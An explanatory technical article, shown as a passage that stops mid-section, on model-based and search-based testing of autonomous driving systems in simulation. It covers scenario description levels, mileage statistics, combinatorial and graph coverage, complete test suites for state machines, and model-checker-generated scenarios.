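# Model-based and search-based testing of autonomous driving systems: what formal models add and what they cost

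## Testing a driving system in simulation: scenarios, models and search

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a human. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the term ADS covers levels 3 to 5. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, but may prompt the driver to take over. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human driver within a limited area. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet. Driver-assistance functions such as emergency braking and adaptive cruise control fall below level 3, but they appear often in the testing literature because much the same test methods work on them.

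Most of these systems are chains of modules. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual order: localisation works out where the vehicle is, perception detects signs and obstacles, prediction estimates where the obstacles will go, planning produces a short trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some newer designs replace the chain with a single end-to-end system that maps sensor data to driving commands. In either design, the part that makes driving decisions is also called the autopilot.

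Developers test an ADS on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Simulation gives them the most control and lets them stage a near-collision without endangering anyone. They cannot run every traffic situation, so they have to choose which ones to test. Model-based testing derives the situations from a formal description of roads, traffic or expected behaviour. Search-based testing runs some situations, scores how dangerous they were, and uses the scores to look for more dangerous ones.

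### What road mileage can and cannot show

Counting crashes on public roads looks like the obvious way to establish whether an ADS is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles that would take. Deaths are rare per mile: in the United States the 2013 rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless fleet truly has a rate 20% lower, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. The mileage n needed to show the difference is

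n = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's. With z₁ = 1.645, there is at most a 5% chance of declaring the fleet safer when it is not (95% significance), and with z₂ = 0.842, there is an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists (80% power). The required distance is 11.3 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars 518 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

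That number is often quoted without all its conditions. Zhong and colleagues, for example, mention the 95% but leave out the power requirement. Without that requirement, the calculation gives about 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss a real advantage of the assumed size half the time. The size of the assumed advantage matters even more. If the fleet were only 5% better than human drivers, the requirement would be 215 billion miles. If it had half the human death rate, the same formula would give roughly 1.1 billion, although that estimate is shaky because it rests on about six expected deaths and the formula uses an approximation meant for more than thirty. Kalra and Paddock regard their figures as optimistic. They treated the human rate as exactly known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013, and they assumed that the software stays the same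 for the whole test.

By the end of June 2026, ten years after this calculation, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own count over an earlier 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries, so Waymo has driven far enough to compare injury rates. For deaths alone, Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

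Even good mileage evidence arrives too late for an engineer who has changed the planning module this week and needs to evaluate the new version before it carries passengers. Waymo's total pools many software releases and describes cars that were already in service. It also contains few instances of any particular rare event, and untested weaknesses are likely to appear in rare events. Simulation can provide both faster results and the rare events, and companies use it heavily. By 2021 Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. Those miles do not count toward Kalra and Paddock's 11.3 billion. Their usefulness depends on which situations they contained and how closely the simulator resembles the road.

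### What happens in a simulation run

A run begins with a map of the lanes, junctions, signs and traffic lights. The tester sets the starting position and speed of the ego vehicle, the one whose driving system is under test, and adds other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The simulator then advances in small time steps. At each step it computes what the ego vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar would register, passes those data to the driving system, receives steering and braking commands, and calculates the new position of every vehicle and pedestrian. This repeats until the ego vehicle reaches its goal, hits something or runs out of time.

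A simulation run differs from replaying a recording because the ADS and the simulated world respond to each other. Zhong and colleagues point out that recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves the recording car's path. They also note that a simple two-dimensional simulator cannot exercise a complete system because it produces none of the raw sensor data that perception needs.

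*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) represents the loop in symbols, where q is the state of the ego vehicle and s is the state of everything else that moves. A test case is the tuple (q₀, s₀, …, sₙ), which gives the ego vehicle's starting state and the full course of the other road users. The ADS produces the sequence q₀, …, qₙ in response, and the two sequences together describe the run. This notation suits scripted traffic. If the simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle, the tester fixes their rules of behaviour instead, and their paths may change depending on what the ADS does.

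A rule or program called the oracle then decides whether the run passed or failed. The simplest oracle checks for collisions. Stricter ones also check traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, or comfort and progress. Many test methods also measure how close the run came to a crash, most often by time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For two cars in one lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Li and colleagues stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from such a number. In a run with a TTC of one second, the system may have driven poorly or responded competently to another driver's mistake.

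### From a sentence to a runnable scenario

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of scenario description, because no single format suits all the work required by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. Experts who assess hazards need ordinary language, such as "on a highway, a slower car in the next lane moves over, just ahead of the ego vehicle". The paper calls this kind of description a functional scenario. Engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a test bench needs exact values so that it can repeat a test.

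Later work added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the sentence and the ranges. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) credits it to Neurohr and colleagues. An abstract scenario records the relations and the order of events in a machine-readable form, still without numerical distances or times. For the cut-in, it would contain three facts in sequence: car B is ahead of the ego vehicle in the adjacent lane; B crosses the lane marking; B is ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, close and slower.

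The logical scenario introduces numbers by giving each parameter a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. The concrete scenario has one value from each range. The figures below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | Value (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 25–33 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of car B | 20–30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap when B enters the lane | 5–60 m | 24 m |
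| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 4 s |

In the concrete version, the ego vehicle closes on B at 8 metres per second across a gap of 24 metres, so the TTC is 3 seconds when B enters the lane. A simulator can now run the case. The description does not specify how the ego vehicle will behave, because that is what the test examines. As *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) stresses, the description therefore does not determine whether the case ends in a crash.

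The ranges can come from regulation or recorded traffic. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a car manufacturer derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN rule. *The ConScenD Dataset* extracted concrete scenarios from highway recordings in line with UN Regulation 157. The outer limits of the ranges should follow from the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the system is designed to drive. For example, the test plan for a system restricted to dry roads should exclude cut-ins on ice. Translating an ODD from words into ranges is error-prone, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) names the mismatch between the verbal and numerical versions as a major source of gaps in specifications.

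Even this small example has too many possible scenarios to test exhaustively. In steps of 1 m/s for the speeds, 5 metres for the gap and half a second for the lane change, the four ranges yield 10,692 concrete scenarios. At one minute per run, these would take one simulator more than a week, and the example leaves out the curve of the road, the traffic behind, rain, low sun and every other vehicle. A regular grid can also miss the worst cases, since they may lie between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it included.

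### Two ways of choosing what to run

Model-based testing needs a formal model, a mathematically precise description from which a program can compute tests. The model may be a list of parameters with their allowed values and the constraints between them, or a state machine of the possible stages of a manoeuvre. For the cut-in, a tester could sort gaps into short, medium and long, closing speeds into low and high, and roads into wet and dry, and have a tool compute a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different parameters occurs at least once. Before anyone starts the simulator, the tool can also report the coverage of these tests. Combinatorial methods, for example, report t-way coverage, which is the share of all value combinations of any t parameters that appear in at least one test.

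Coverage is measured against the model, so a hazard that the tester left out of the model does not lower the percentage. Menzel and colleagues made a related complaint in 2018, that combinatorial methods and boundary values generated tests systematically but offered no way to determine a meaningful coverage. Model-based testing uses a precise description, as formal verification does, but it does not try to prove that a system is safe throughout its ODD. Zhong and colleagues knew of no verification method that handled a complete ADS, largely because it is hard to prove properties of the neural networks used in perception.

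Search-based testing needs a simulator, the ADS, a space of parameters and a fitness function, which is the score the search optimises. A search might begin by running twenty random cut-ins and recording the smallest TTC in each. It keeps the most dangerous ones, changes or recombines their parameter values, runs the new scenarios, and repeats until the computing budget runs out. Such evolutionary algorithms are common among the 32 papers that Zhong and colleagues collected, alongside simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. The result is a set of concrete scenarios in which the ADS failed or nearly failed, which an engineer can replay to start debugging. If a search finds no such scenarios, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may be good or the search may have covered the wrong part of the parameter space.

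Model-based and search-based testing overlap in practice. A search needs parameters and ranges, and choosing them already creates a simple model of traffic. Many formal methods also end by choosing numbers, because a simulator accepts only concrete values. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) uses tools from both approaches. It treats qualitative relations between cars as constraints and uses a search algorithm to find coordinates that satisfy them. This search looks for a scene that fits a description, whereas search-based testing looks for a run in which the ADS performs badly. A workable way to distinguish the two approaches is therefore to ask whether the structure of a model or the outcome of earlier runs guides the choice of the next test.

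Models of behaviour also need a notation for time. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about a sequence of states, such as the successive moments of a simulation run. "Always p" means p holds in the current state and every later one, "eventually p" means it holds in the current state or a later one, and "next p" means it holds in the state immediately after the current one. A requirement for the cut-in could be written as "always, if a car has cut in, eventually the gap is safe again".

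The same notation can describe traffic as well as requirements, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses temporal logic for abstract scenarios. The operators also match two kinds of goal that Sifakis (2026) distinguishes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. A car must avoid collisions continuously, which is expressed with "always", but it has to complete a parking manoeuvre only once, which is expressed with "eventually". A useful oracle needs both operators, because a car that stays parked satisfies many "always" requirements.

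Choosing between models and search, or deciding how much effort to put into each, depends on four questions. The first is what a finished set of tests has covered, and whether that claim extends to situations that nobody ran. The second is whether the failures are real. In the illustrative ranges above, the fastest ego vehicle can meet the slowest car B at a gap of 5 metres. Avoiding a crash would then take braking of almost 17 m/s², far more than an ordinary road car can achieve, so a collision there would not be evidence about the quality of the ADS. The third is how well simulator results match what the same vehicle would do on the road. The fourth is how much computing time each approach needs, given that a search may need thousands of runs, and how many hours specialists must spend building a model and keeping it up to date.

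## Combinatorial tests from a model of the driving environment

Combinatorial tools compute tests from an input model, which lists the parameters, their allowed values and the constraints. For a driving system, the model has to describe everything that may vary around the ego vehicle, and testers can derive it from an ontology. The number t in t-way coverage, called the strength, is usually 2 or 3.

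### From an ontology to simulator files

An ontology formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, built one for automatic emergency braking. It contains concepts, such as a pedestrian, and attributes, such as starting speed, each with a finite set of values. It also contains relations, which specify that one concept is part of another and how many times it may occur. A scenario has one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. The content comes from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Those protocols define seven classes of scenario, including a stationary car ahead and a child who steps out from behind an obstruction.

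A conversion program flattens the ontology into an input model. The program starts at the top concept, follows the relations downwards, and creates one parameter for each attribute of each object that might appear. Two possible pedestrians therefore produce two starting speeds, two positions, and so on. The list has a fixed length, so a scenario with only one pedestrian still has fields for the second. The program deals with this by adding a constraint:

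number of pedestrians = 1 ⇒ pedestrian 2 start speed = NULL and pedestrian 2 type = NULL and …

NULL marks an empty field, and the full constraint sets all seven of the second pedestrian's fields to NULL. Other constraints rule out vehicles or pedestrians that overlap. Without them, the program would generate tests for scenes that no simulator could stage. A constraint that is too strict removes legitimate combinations from the set to be covered, but the coverage figure stays at 100%.

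The conversion can also work level by level, computing a small set of tests for each concept and treating each test as a single value one level up. This keeps related attributes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, because two instances of a concept with n possible values give n² pairs. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving* compares two conversion algorithms on ontologies of different sizes.

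Klück and colleagues computed 978 tests from their input model to cover pairs of values and 21,418 to cover triples. Each test is a row of values, which a script converts to a file in OpenSCENARIO, an XML format for driving scenarios. The simulator runs the file with the braking system in the loop, and the oracle uses the time-to-collision to check for a crash.

### How the covering algorithm works

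A covering array is a set of tests in which all t-way combinations occur. IPOG, the algorithm Klück and colleagues used, builds one by adding parameters one at a time. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through a small example with two parameters that have two values each and one that has three. In driving terms, the road could be dry or wet, the light day or night, and the other road user a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian.

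For pairs, the algorithm starts with all four combinations of road and light. It then adds a road user to each test, choosing the one that covers the most new pairs. Test 1 gets a car. In test 2, a car would add only one new pair, since "dry, car" already occurs, so the algorithm picks a cyclist, which adds two. This step, called horizontal growth, leaves four pairs uncovered: a cyclist on a wet road, a cyclist by day, a pedestrian on a dry road and a pedestrian at night. Vertical growth then adds two tests to cover them.

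| Test | Road | Light | Other road user | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | car | horizontal |
| 2 | dry | night | cyclist | horizontal |
| 3 | wet | day | pedestrian | horizontal |
| 4 | wet | night | car | horizontal |
| 5 | wet | day | cyclist | vertical |
| 6 | dry | night | pedestrian | vertical |

Six tests replace the twelve full combinations. Six is the minimum, because road and road user alone form six pairs of values and each test contains only one of them. But the algorithm is greedy and does not always reach the minimum. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, extends the method from pairs to combinations of any number t of parameters. In its three-way example, with three parameters of two values and one of three, the algorithm starts with 8 tests and ends with 14, where at least 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 are needed.

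### How many tests a given strength needs

Ten parameters with 5 values each and no constraints have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations. The parameters form 45 pairs with 25 value combinations each, which makes 1,125 value pairs to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests are necessary. For triples, 120 groups of three parameters with 125 combinations each give 15,000 value triples, which need at least 125 tests. Lei and colleagues ran IPOG on this configuration. The last column of the table below assumes one simulator and one minute per run.

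| t | Value combinations to cover | Lower bound on tests | Tests from IPOG | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 | 48 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 | 308 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 | 1,843 | 31 hours |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3,125 | 10,119 | 7 days |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 | 50,920 | 35 days |

The number of tests grows roughly as dᵗ × log n, where d is the number of values per parameter and n the number of parameters, so adding parameters increases it much less than adding values. At t = 4 with five values per parameter, Lei and colleagues needed 1,843 tests for 10 parameters and 2,497 for 15. Doubling the values to 10 for each of the 10 parameters raised the count from 1,843 to 28,985, close to the factor of 2⁴ that the formula predicts. A tester who can run only a fixed number of tests can therefore cover many coarse parameters more easily than a few fine ones.

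### What the guarantee leaves out

Running the whole suite guarantees that, for every choice of t parameters, each combination of their listed values that the constraints allow appears in at least one of the scenarios run. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the driving system or on luck in generating the tests.

A t-way test suite does not guarantee to include every combination of more than t values, although it includes some by chance. The pairwise suite of Klück and colleagues contained 42% of the possible three-way combinations, 13% of the four-way and 4% of the five-way.

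Combinatorial coverage also applies only to the listed values. Suppose a tester represents the gap in a cut-in by 5, 20, 40 and 60 metres, and the ADS brakes too late only when the gap is between 10 and 15 metres. The suite can reach 100% coverage at any strength and still miss the fault. To reduce this risk, testers usually divide the range into intervals within which the system should behave the same way, but for a driving system they rarely know where those intervals end. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a two-stage method in which combinatorial testing picks the intervals and random sampling then picks a value within each, often according to how frequently it occurs in real traffic. This spreads the tests across each interval, but sampling by traffic frequency will rarely select dangerous values that are rare on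 the road.

Omitted parameters do not lower the percentage either. The ontology for emergency braking described only the moving participants, not the road layout or traffic infrastructure. Klück and colleagues call the ontology's completeness a significant concern and warn that the failures they found might not appear once the model includes the road. The road can be added, since combinatorial testing can also derive junction types from an ontology. Li and colleagues say this should be done deliberately because routes chosen at random are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently, and rare layouts can require a very large number of cases.

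Time is harder to add to the model because a row of parameter values doesn't record the order of events. It cannot distinguish a pedestrian who steps out before the car ahead brakes from one who steps out afterwards, unless the tester makes that order a parameter. The row also describes what the tester set up, which may differ from what happened. If the ego vehicle approaches slowly, the pedestrian may have crossed before it arrives, but the run still counts as covering a conflict that never took place. Randomness in the simulator can also hide failures. If a combination occurs in only one test and causes a failure in one run out of five, running the suite once will miss the failure four times out of five.

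### The claim that six parameters are enough

The case for stopping at a small t rests on an observation that NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the interaction rule: one or two parameters trigger most software failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and none or almost none need more than six. If no fault needs more than t parameters, a t-way suite is in some sense equivalent to an exhaustive one.

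Much of the evidence appears in a 2004 paper, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, who analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Among 109 medical device recalls with usable descriptions, testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Of the software covered, the most similar to a driving system was the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which operated the spacecraft without human intervention. Pairwise tests of that software found over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces.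 That study did not determine how many parameters the remaining bugs required.

Kuhn and colleagues limited their conclusion to variables with a few discrete values and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, and they expected the approach to be less effective for real-time software. Driving software falls outside all of these limits. Their data also include only faults that someone had found and reported, and a fault that needs nine simultaneous conditions is less likely to be among them.

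NIST nevertheless applies the rule to self-driving cars. Its page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, repeats the limit of six factors and concludes that testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. It cites a fatal Tesla crash, which it describes as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. But the number of factors depends on the parameters chosen for the input model, so the limit of six has no fixed meaning until someone has chosen them. If the model had a single parameter for the contrast between truck and sky, the same crash would have three factors, while adding the car's speed to NIST's four might make it five.

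There is a more fundamental reason to doubt that the six-factor limit applies to neural networks. A 2019 tutorial by SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, notes that the distribution of faults by number of parameters resembles the distribution of conditions in the branches of program code. That would explain the limit for conventional software, because programmers seldom write an "if" statement with more than a few conditions. A neural network that recognises trucks in camera images has no such statements, which is also the reason NIST gives for why older coverage measures fail for neural networks.

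No study has established an upper bound on the interaction strength needed for driving. Klück and colleagues call the necessary strength an open question. Their experiment shows only that pairwise testing was insufficient for one of two braking systems, where the suite missed one of five crash types. NIST also acknowledges that combinatorial testing does not guarantee finding all defects. A 3-way or 4-way suite is a sound way to spread tests over an input model, but no evidence supports calling it "effectively exhaustive" for an ADS.

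### Road scenes as graphs

A graph describes traffic more naturally than a flat list of parameters, because the number of road users varies and what matters is often how they relate, such as who is behind whom and in which lane. The graph's nodes are vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, and its edges are relations such as "behind" or "left of". Graph generation then replaces the covering array, and the tests are all the different graphs that satisfy a set of rules, up to some maximum number of nodes.

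*Towards System-Level Testing with Coverage Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles* (Majzik, Semeráth and colleagues, 2019) proposed a programme of this kind in a conference track for new ideas. It responded to research that mostly examined single components, whereas safety also requires assurance for the vehicle as a whole. A later project, *Testing Autonomous Vehicles with the Systematic Generation of Traffic Situations*, combines a graph-modelling tool with driving simulators. The tool uses partial model refinement, which starts with an incomplete graph, fills in undecided nodes and relations step by step, and abandons any branch that breaks a rule. The project describes scalable graph generation as essential. Even five vehicles form 20 ordered pairs, so a single yes-or-no relation allows 2²⁰, or about a million, graphs before rules and symmetry reduce the number.

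In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) limit the number of graphs by generating only those relevant to a given traffic rule. They write each rule in temporal logic as a precondition, which describes when the rule applies, and a postcondition, which describes what the ego vehicle must then do. Their program lists every graph that satisfies the precondition, up to a limit on the number of road users, and discards contradictions and duplicates. It then places the vehicles on a map in the CARLA simulator and plans paths that should produce the situation.

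In a rule about following distance, for example, the precondition begins with a moment when the ego vehicle is not yet following another car too closely, which is defined as being too close, in the same lane and behind. At least one of these three facts must therefore be false. This can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, but only four are physically possible. Across all the rules, 15 of 21 graphs were feasible. If a coverage figure counted the six infeasible graphs, it could never exceed 71%, so a graph-based percentage is hard to interpret unless someone has determined which graphs are feasible.

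With four runs per graph, STADA covered 12 of the 15 feasible configurations for each of two driving agents. The best alternative, random placement with ten times as many vehicles, covered 5. A configuration counted as covered only if it occurred during a run, which is a stricter test than its presence in an input file. Coverage therefore also depended on how the agent drove. One precondition required the ego vehicle to overtake through the opposing lane, which neither agent did, because their training had not included it. Another required two cars to enter an intersection in the same simulation step, a twentieth of a second. No method achieved that, but STADA succeeded once Saha and colleagues replaced "next" with "eventually" in the formula. The experiment did not count how many driving faults the tests revealed.

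### Measuring coverage against recorded traffic

Graphs can also be used to check a set of tests against real traffic. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) turned each scene into a graph with four kinds of relation: leading, following, neighbouring and opposite. They defined 18 small pattern graphs by hand, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection, and used a program to search for each one in 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the nodes. The remaining 38% reveals traffic that the patterns do not describe, which t-way coverage cannot do.

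The comparison also exposed gaps in the simulated data. Cut-outs, in which a car leaves the lane it shares with the vehicle behind it, occurred at intersections in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following combined with overtaking occurred in 15.2% of the recorded scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. Speeds sometimes differed even when both sets contained a pattern. In one common pattern, the simulation had too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. These gaps come from the script that Mühlenstädt and Bause used to generate random traffic, and a different script could fill them. Recorded traffic is also a limited standard for comparison because it contains few rare events.

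The other method uses a neural network instead of hand-written patterns. The network converts each scene graph into a list of 192 numbers and is trained to give similar scenes similar lists. Engineers can use the distances between lists to find near-duplicates, or to find the simulated scene closest to a recorded one. But the method doesn't define a set of things to cover, so "80% covered" has no obvious meaning.

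Other measures go back to categories but take them from the finished run. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts each run by its place in the ODD, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the behaviour, the type of failure and whether the run is valid as evidence. It then computes

coverage = α × (weighted average of single-category coverage) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The pairs are there because failures often arise from a context and a behaviour together. A single score is convenient for comparing test suites, but it can hide the difference between them. With α at one half, a suite that covers every single category and 40% of the pairs scores 70%, and so does a suite that covers 70% of each. The types of failure cause a further difficulty: a driving system that avoids some of them leaves those categories empty, so better driving can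 lower the coverage score.

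## Tests from behavioural models: state machines and model checkers

A behavioural model specifies what can happen next in each situation, so tests computed from it include the order of events, which a row of parameter values leaves out. The model can describe the driving software or the traffic around the car. A tester can use a state machine of the software to compute a test suite that detects every fault of a stated kind, but only if the software meets strict conditions. A model checker can use a model of the traffic to compute scenarios in which other cars make a chosen sequence of moves. Testers can run those scenarios with any ADS, including one built with machine learning.

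### Conformance and complete test suites

A finite state machine has a fixed set of states. In each state, every input produces an output and either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one. An implementation conforms to a reference machine when the two satisfy a chosen relation. The simplest is equivalence, which requires the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) call a test suite complete if, under certain hypotheses about the implementation, every correct implementation passes all its tests and every faulty one fails at least one.

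Those hypotheses are unavoidable because any finite suite has a longest test, and a faulty program could behave correctly for that many steps and fail on the next one. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that, in general, no suite is complete against all possible machines. But a program that waits before it fails needs extra states to count the steps, so limiting the number of states rules it out. A k-complete suite detects every faulty implementation that has at most k more states than the reference machine.

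The W-method, which dates from the 1970s, builds such suites. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write it as

T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

C is a set of input sequences that together reach every state. W is a set of input sequences whose outputs distinguish any two different states. Σ^(≤k+1) is the set of all sequences of up to k + 1 inputs. Each test brings the machine to a state with a sequence from C, applies a sequence from Σ^(≤k+1), and then uses W to check which state the machine has reached.

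Kocsis and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts whenever the second-to-last letter was an a. It needs four states to keep track of the last two letters. The empty sequence, a, aa and ab reach the four states, and the empty sequence and a are enough to tell them apart. For k = 0, the formula gives 14 test sequences, all of them prefixes of five sequences: ba, aaaa, aaba, abaa and abba. A tester who reads the output after every letter can therefore establish equivalence in five runs, if the implementation has at most four states. Equivalence means that the outputs match for all of the infinitely many input sequences, which is a far stronger conclusion than t-way coverage allows.

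### Four steps from a controller to its tests

Eder and colleagues apply the idea to the controller of a driverless freight train. The controller's inputs include real numbers, such as position and speed, but it has only three outputs: accelerate, coast and brake. The construction has four steps.

1. Divide the inputs into classes within which the controller should behave the same way. The transitions of the model carry conditions, called guards, such as "there is an obstacle" or "the speed is above the maximum". Every combination of true and false guards that some input can satisfy forms a class. The train controller has 28 classes. One contains all inputs with the power off, because nothing else matters then.
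2. Replace the model with a finite state machine that takes the names of the classes as inputs. This machine has 28 inputs, three outputs and six states.
3. Apply a complete test strategy to the machine. Eder and colleagues used the H-method, which usually needs fewer tests than the W-method, and obtained about 600 tests. None has more than four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to try an input, and one to identify the state that follows.
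4. Choose concrete values from each class. One test starts with the train powered and at rest, without permission to move, and expects zero acceleration. It then grants permission to travel to the 10,000-metre mark and expects the train to accelerate.

The last step needs more care when the outputs are formulas instead of fixed commands. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) gives an example with six guards over the integers and five output formulas: 0, x, x², 2x and x + 1. Four test values, −11, −2, 7 and 14, can represent all the integers. At least one of them lies in every possible overlap of two guards, and the five formulas give five different results at each value. The value 2 would be a poor choice because 2x and x² both equal 4 there, so a program that used one in place of the other would pass.

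Passing a suite built this way proves that the code matches the model if the implementation has no more states than the tester assumed, uses only guards and output formulas from known, finite lists, is deterministic, and can be reliably reset before every test. The train controller would break the condition on guards if it contained a mistaken extra condition that released the brakes between 13.1 and 13.2 m/s. The chosen representatives would almost certainly miss that range, and the controller would pass.

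Eder and colleagues address this with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. For safety-critical software the code has to be available anyway, and an analysis tool can list its conditions and count its states. Knowing the number of states also keeps the test suite small, because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states the tester cannot rule out. In the W-method, each extra state allows one more arbitrary input in the middle of a test, so with 28 possible inputs, a single extra state could increase the number of tests from 600 to almost 17,000.

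### Why a learned driving policy does not qualify

In a learned policy, the neural network's trained weights determine when the vehicle brakes, so there are no "if" statements that static analysis could list as guards. Many common networks divide their inputs into finitely many regions with a simple formula in each, but there are far too many regions to test one by one, and they may not correspond to conditions such as "obstacle ahead".

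The limit on states is a smaller problem for networks that react only to the current camera image, because formally they have a single state. A network that carries information from one image to the next stores it as a long list of numbers, which gives no useful limit on the number of states.

A complete suite also needs a reference machine that defines correct behaviour, and nobody has written down the correct steering command for every class of camera image. Eder and colleagues exclude neural networks from their method. They also acknowledge that many autonomous systems are too complex for a comprehensive model, so developers specify them through libraries of scenarios.

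Equivalence is too strict for driving, where several speeds may be equally acceptable. A looser relation called ioco, for input-output conformance, lets the specification permit several outputs and requires only that the implementation produce no others. Bonifacio and Moura (2019), in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems*, proved that, in the worst case, an ioco-complete test suite grows at least as fast as 1.61ᵐ, where m is the number of states in the largest implementation considered. That expression is about 14,000 for 20 states and 22 billion for 50.

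Peleska and his co-authors later turned to statistics for learned perception. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) consider a network that detects obstacles on railway tracks. They propose approximating the regions of images that the network classifies as obstacles, then drawing obstacle images at random until every region has received at least one. If many images fit none of the regions, the developers retrain the network and start again. This gives an estimate of the probability that the network still misses some kind of obstacle. For a low-speed freight train with three combined detection modules, each with two independent channels, they calculate a rate of less than one dangerous miss in ten million hours.

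Complete test suites remain suitable for conventional parts of an autonomous vehicle. In the train design, the logic that reacts to a reported obstacle or switches to a restricted mode contains no neural network, and Gleirscher and colleagues expect conventional methods to suffice for it. In road vehicles, the logic with which an ADS hands control back to a driver is a similar candidate for complete testing. Even for these parts, the tests examine a module and do not represent realistic journeys. One freight-train test places the train close to its destination without any approach and ends while it is still accelerating. Eder and colleagues therefore recommend separate, scenario-based tests for the complete vehicle.

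### Asking a model checker for a scenario

A model checker takes a formal model and a statement in temporal logic, and searches for a run of the model that violates the statement. If it finds one, it returns that run step by step as a counterexample. Engineers normally use counterexamples to find design errors, but the VIVAS framework uses them as tests. It gives the model checker the statement that a particular traffic scenario never occurs. If the model allows the scenario, the counterexample shows how each car must move to bring it about.

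Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, applied this to highway driving with the model checker nuXmv. Their model has three cars travelling in the same direction on three lanes. The ego vehicle starts from rest in the middle lane, with a stationary car on each side. At each one-second step, the checker may give the other cars any acceleration between −4.6 and 5.6 m/s², up to a top speed of 12 m/s, and may move them one lane sideways. After changing lanes, a car must wait six steps before it can change again, because a lane change takes one step in the model but several seconds on a road.

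In the model, the ego vehicle follows a simple rule that assumes perfect perception. It stays in its lane, cruises at 5 m/s, and brakes as hard as possible when the time to reach a car ahead at its present speed is no longer than the time it needs to stop. Another constraint excludes every run in which two cars in the same lane come within 7 metres of each other, so the model contains no crashes. Crashes can appear only in the simulator, where an actual driving agent replaces the rule.

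To describe scenarios, Goyal and colleagues put a 3×3 grid around the ego vehicle and number the eight cells that surround it.

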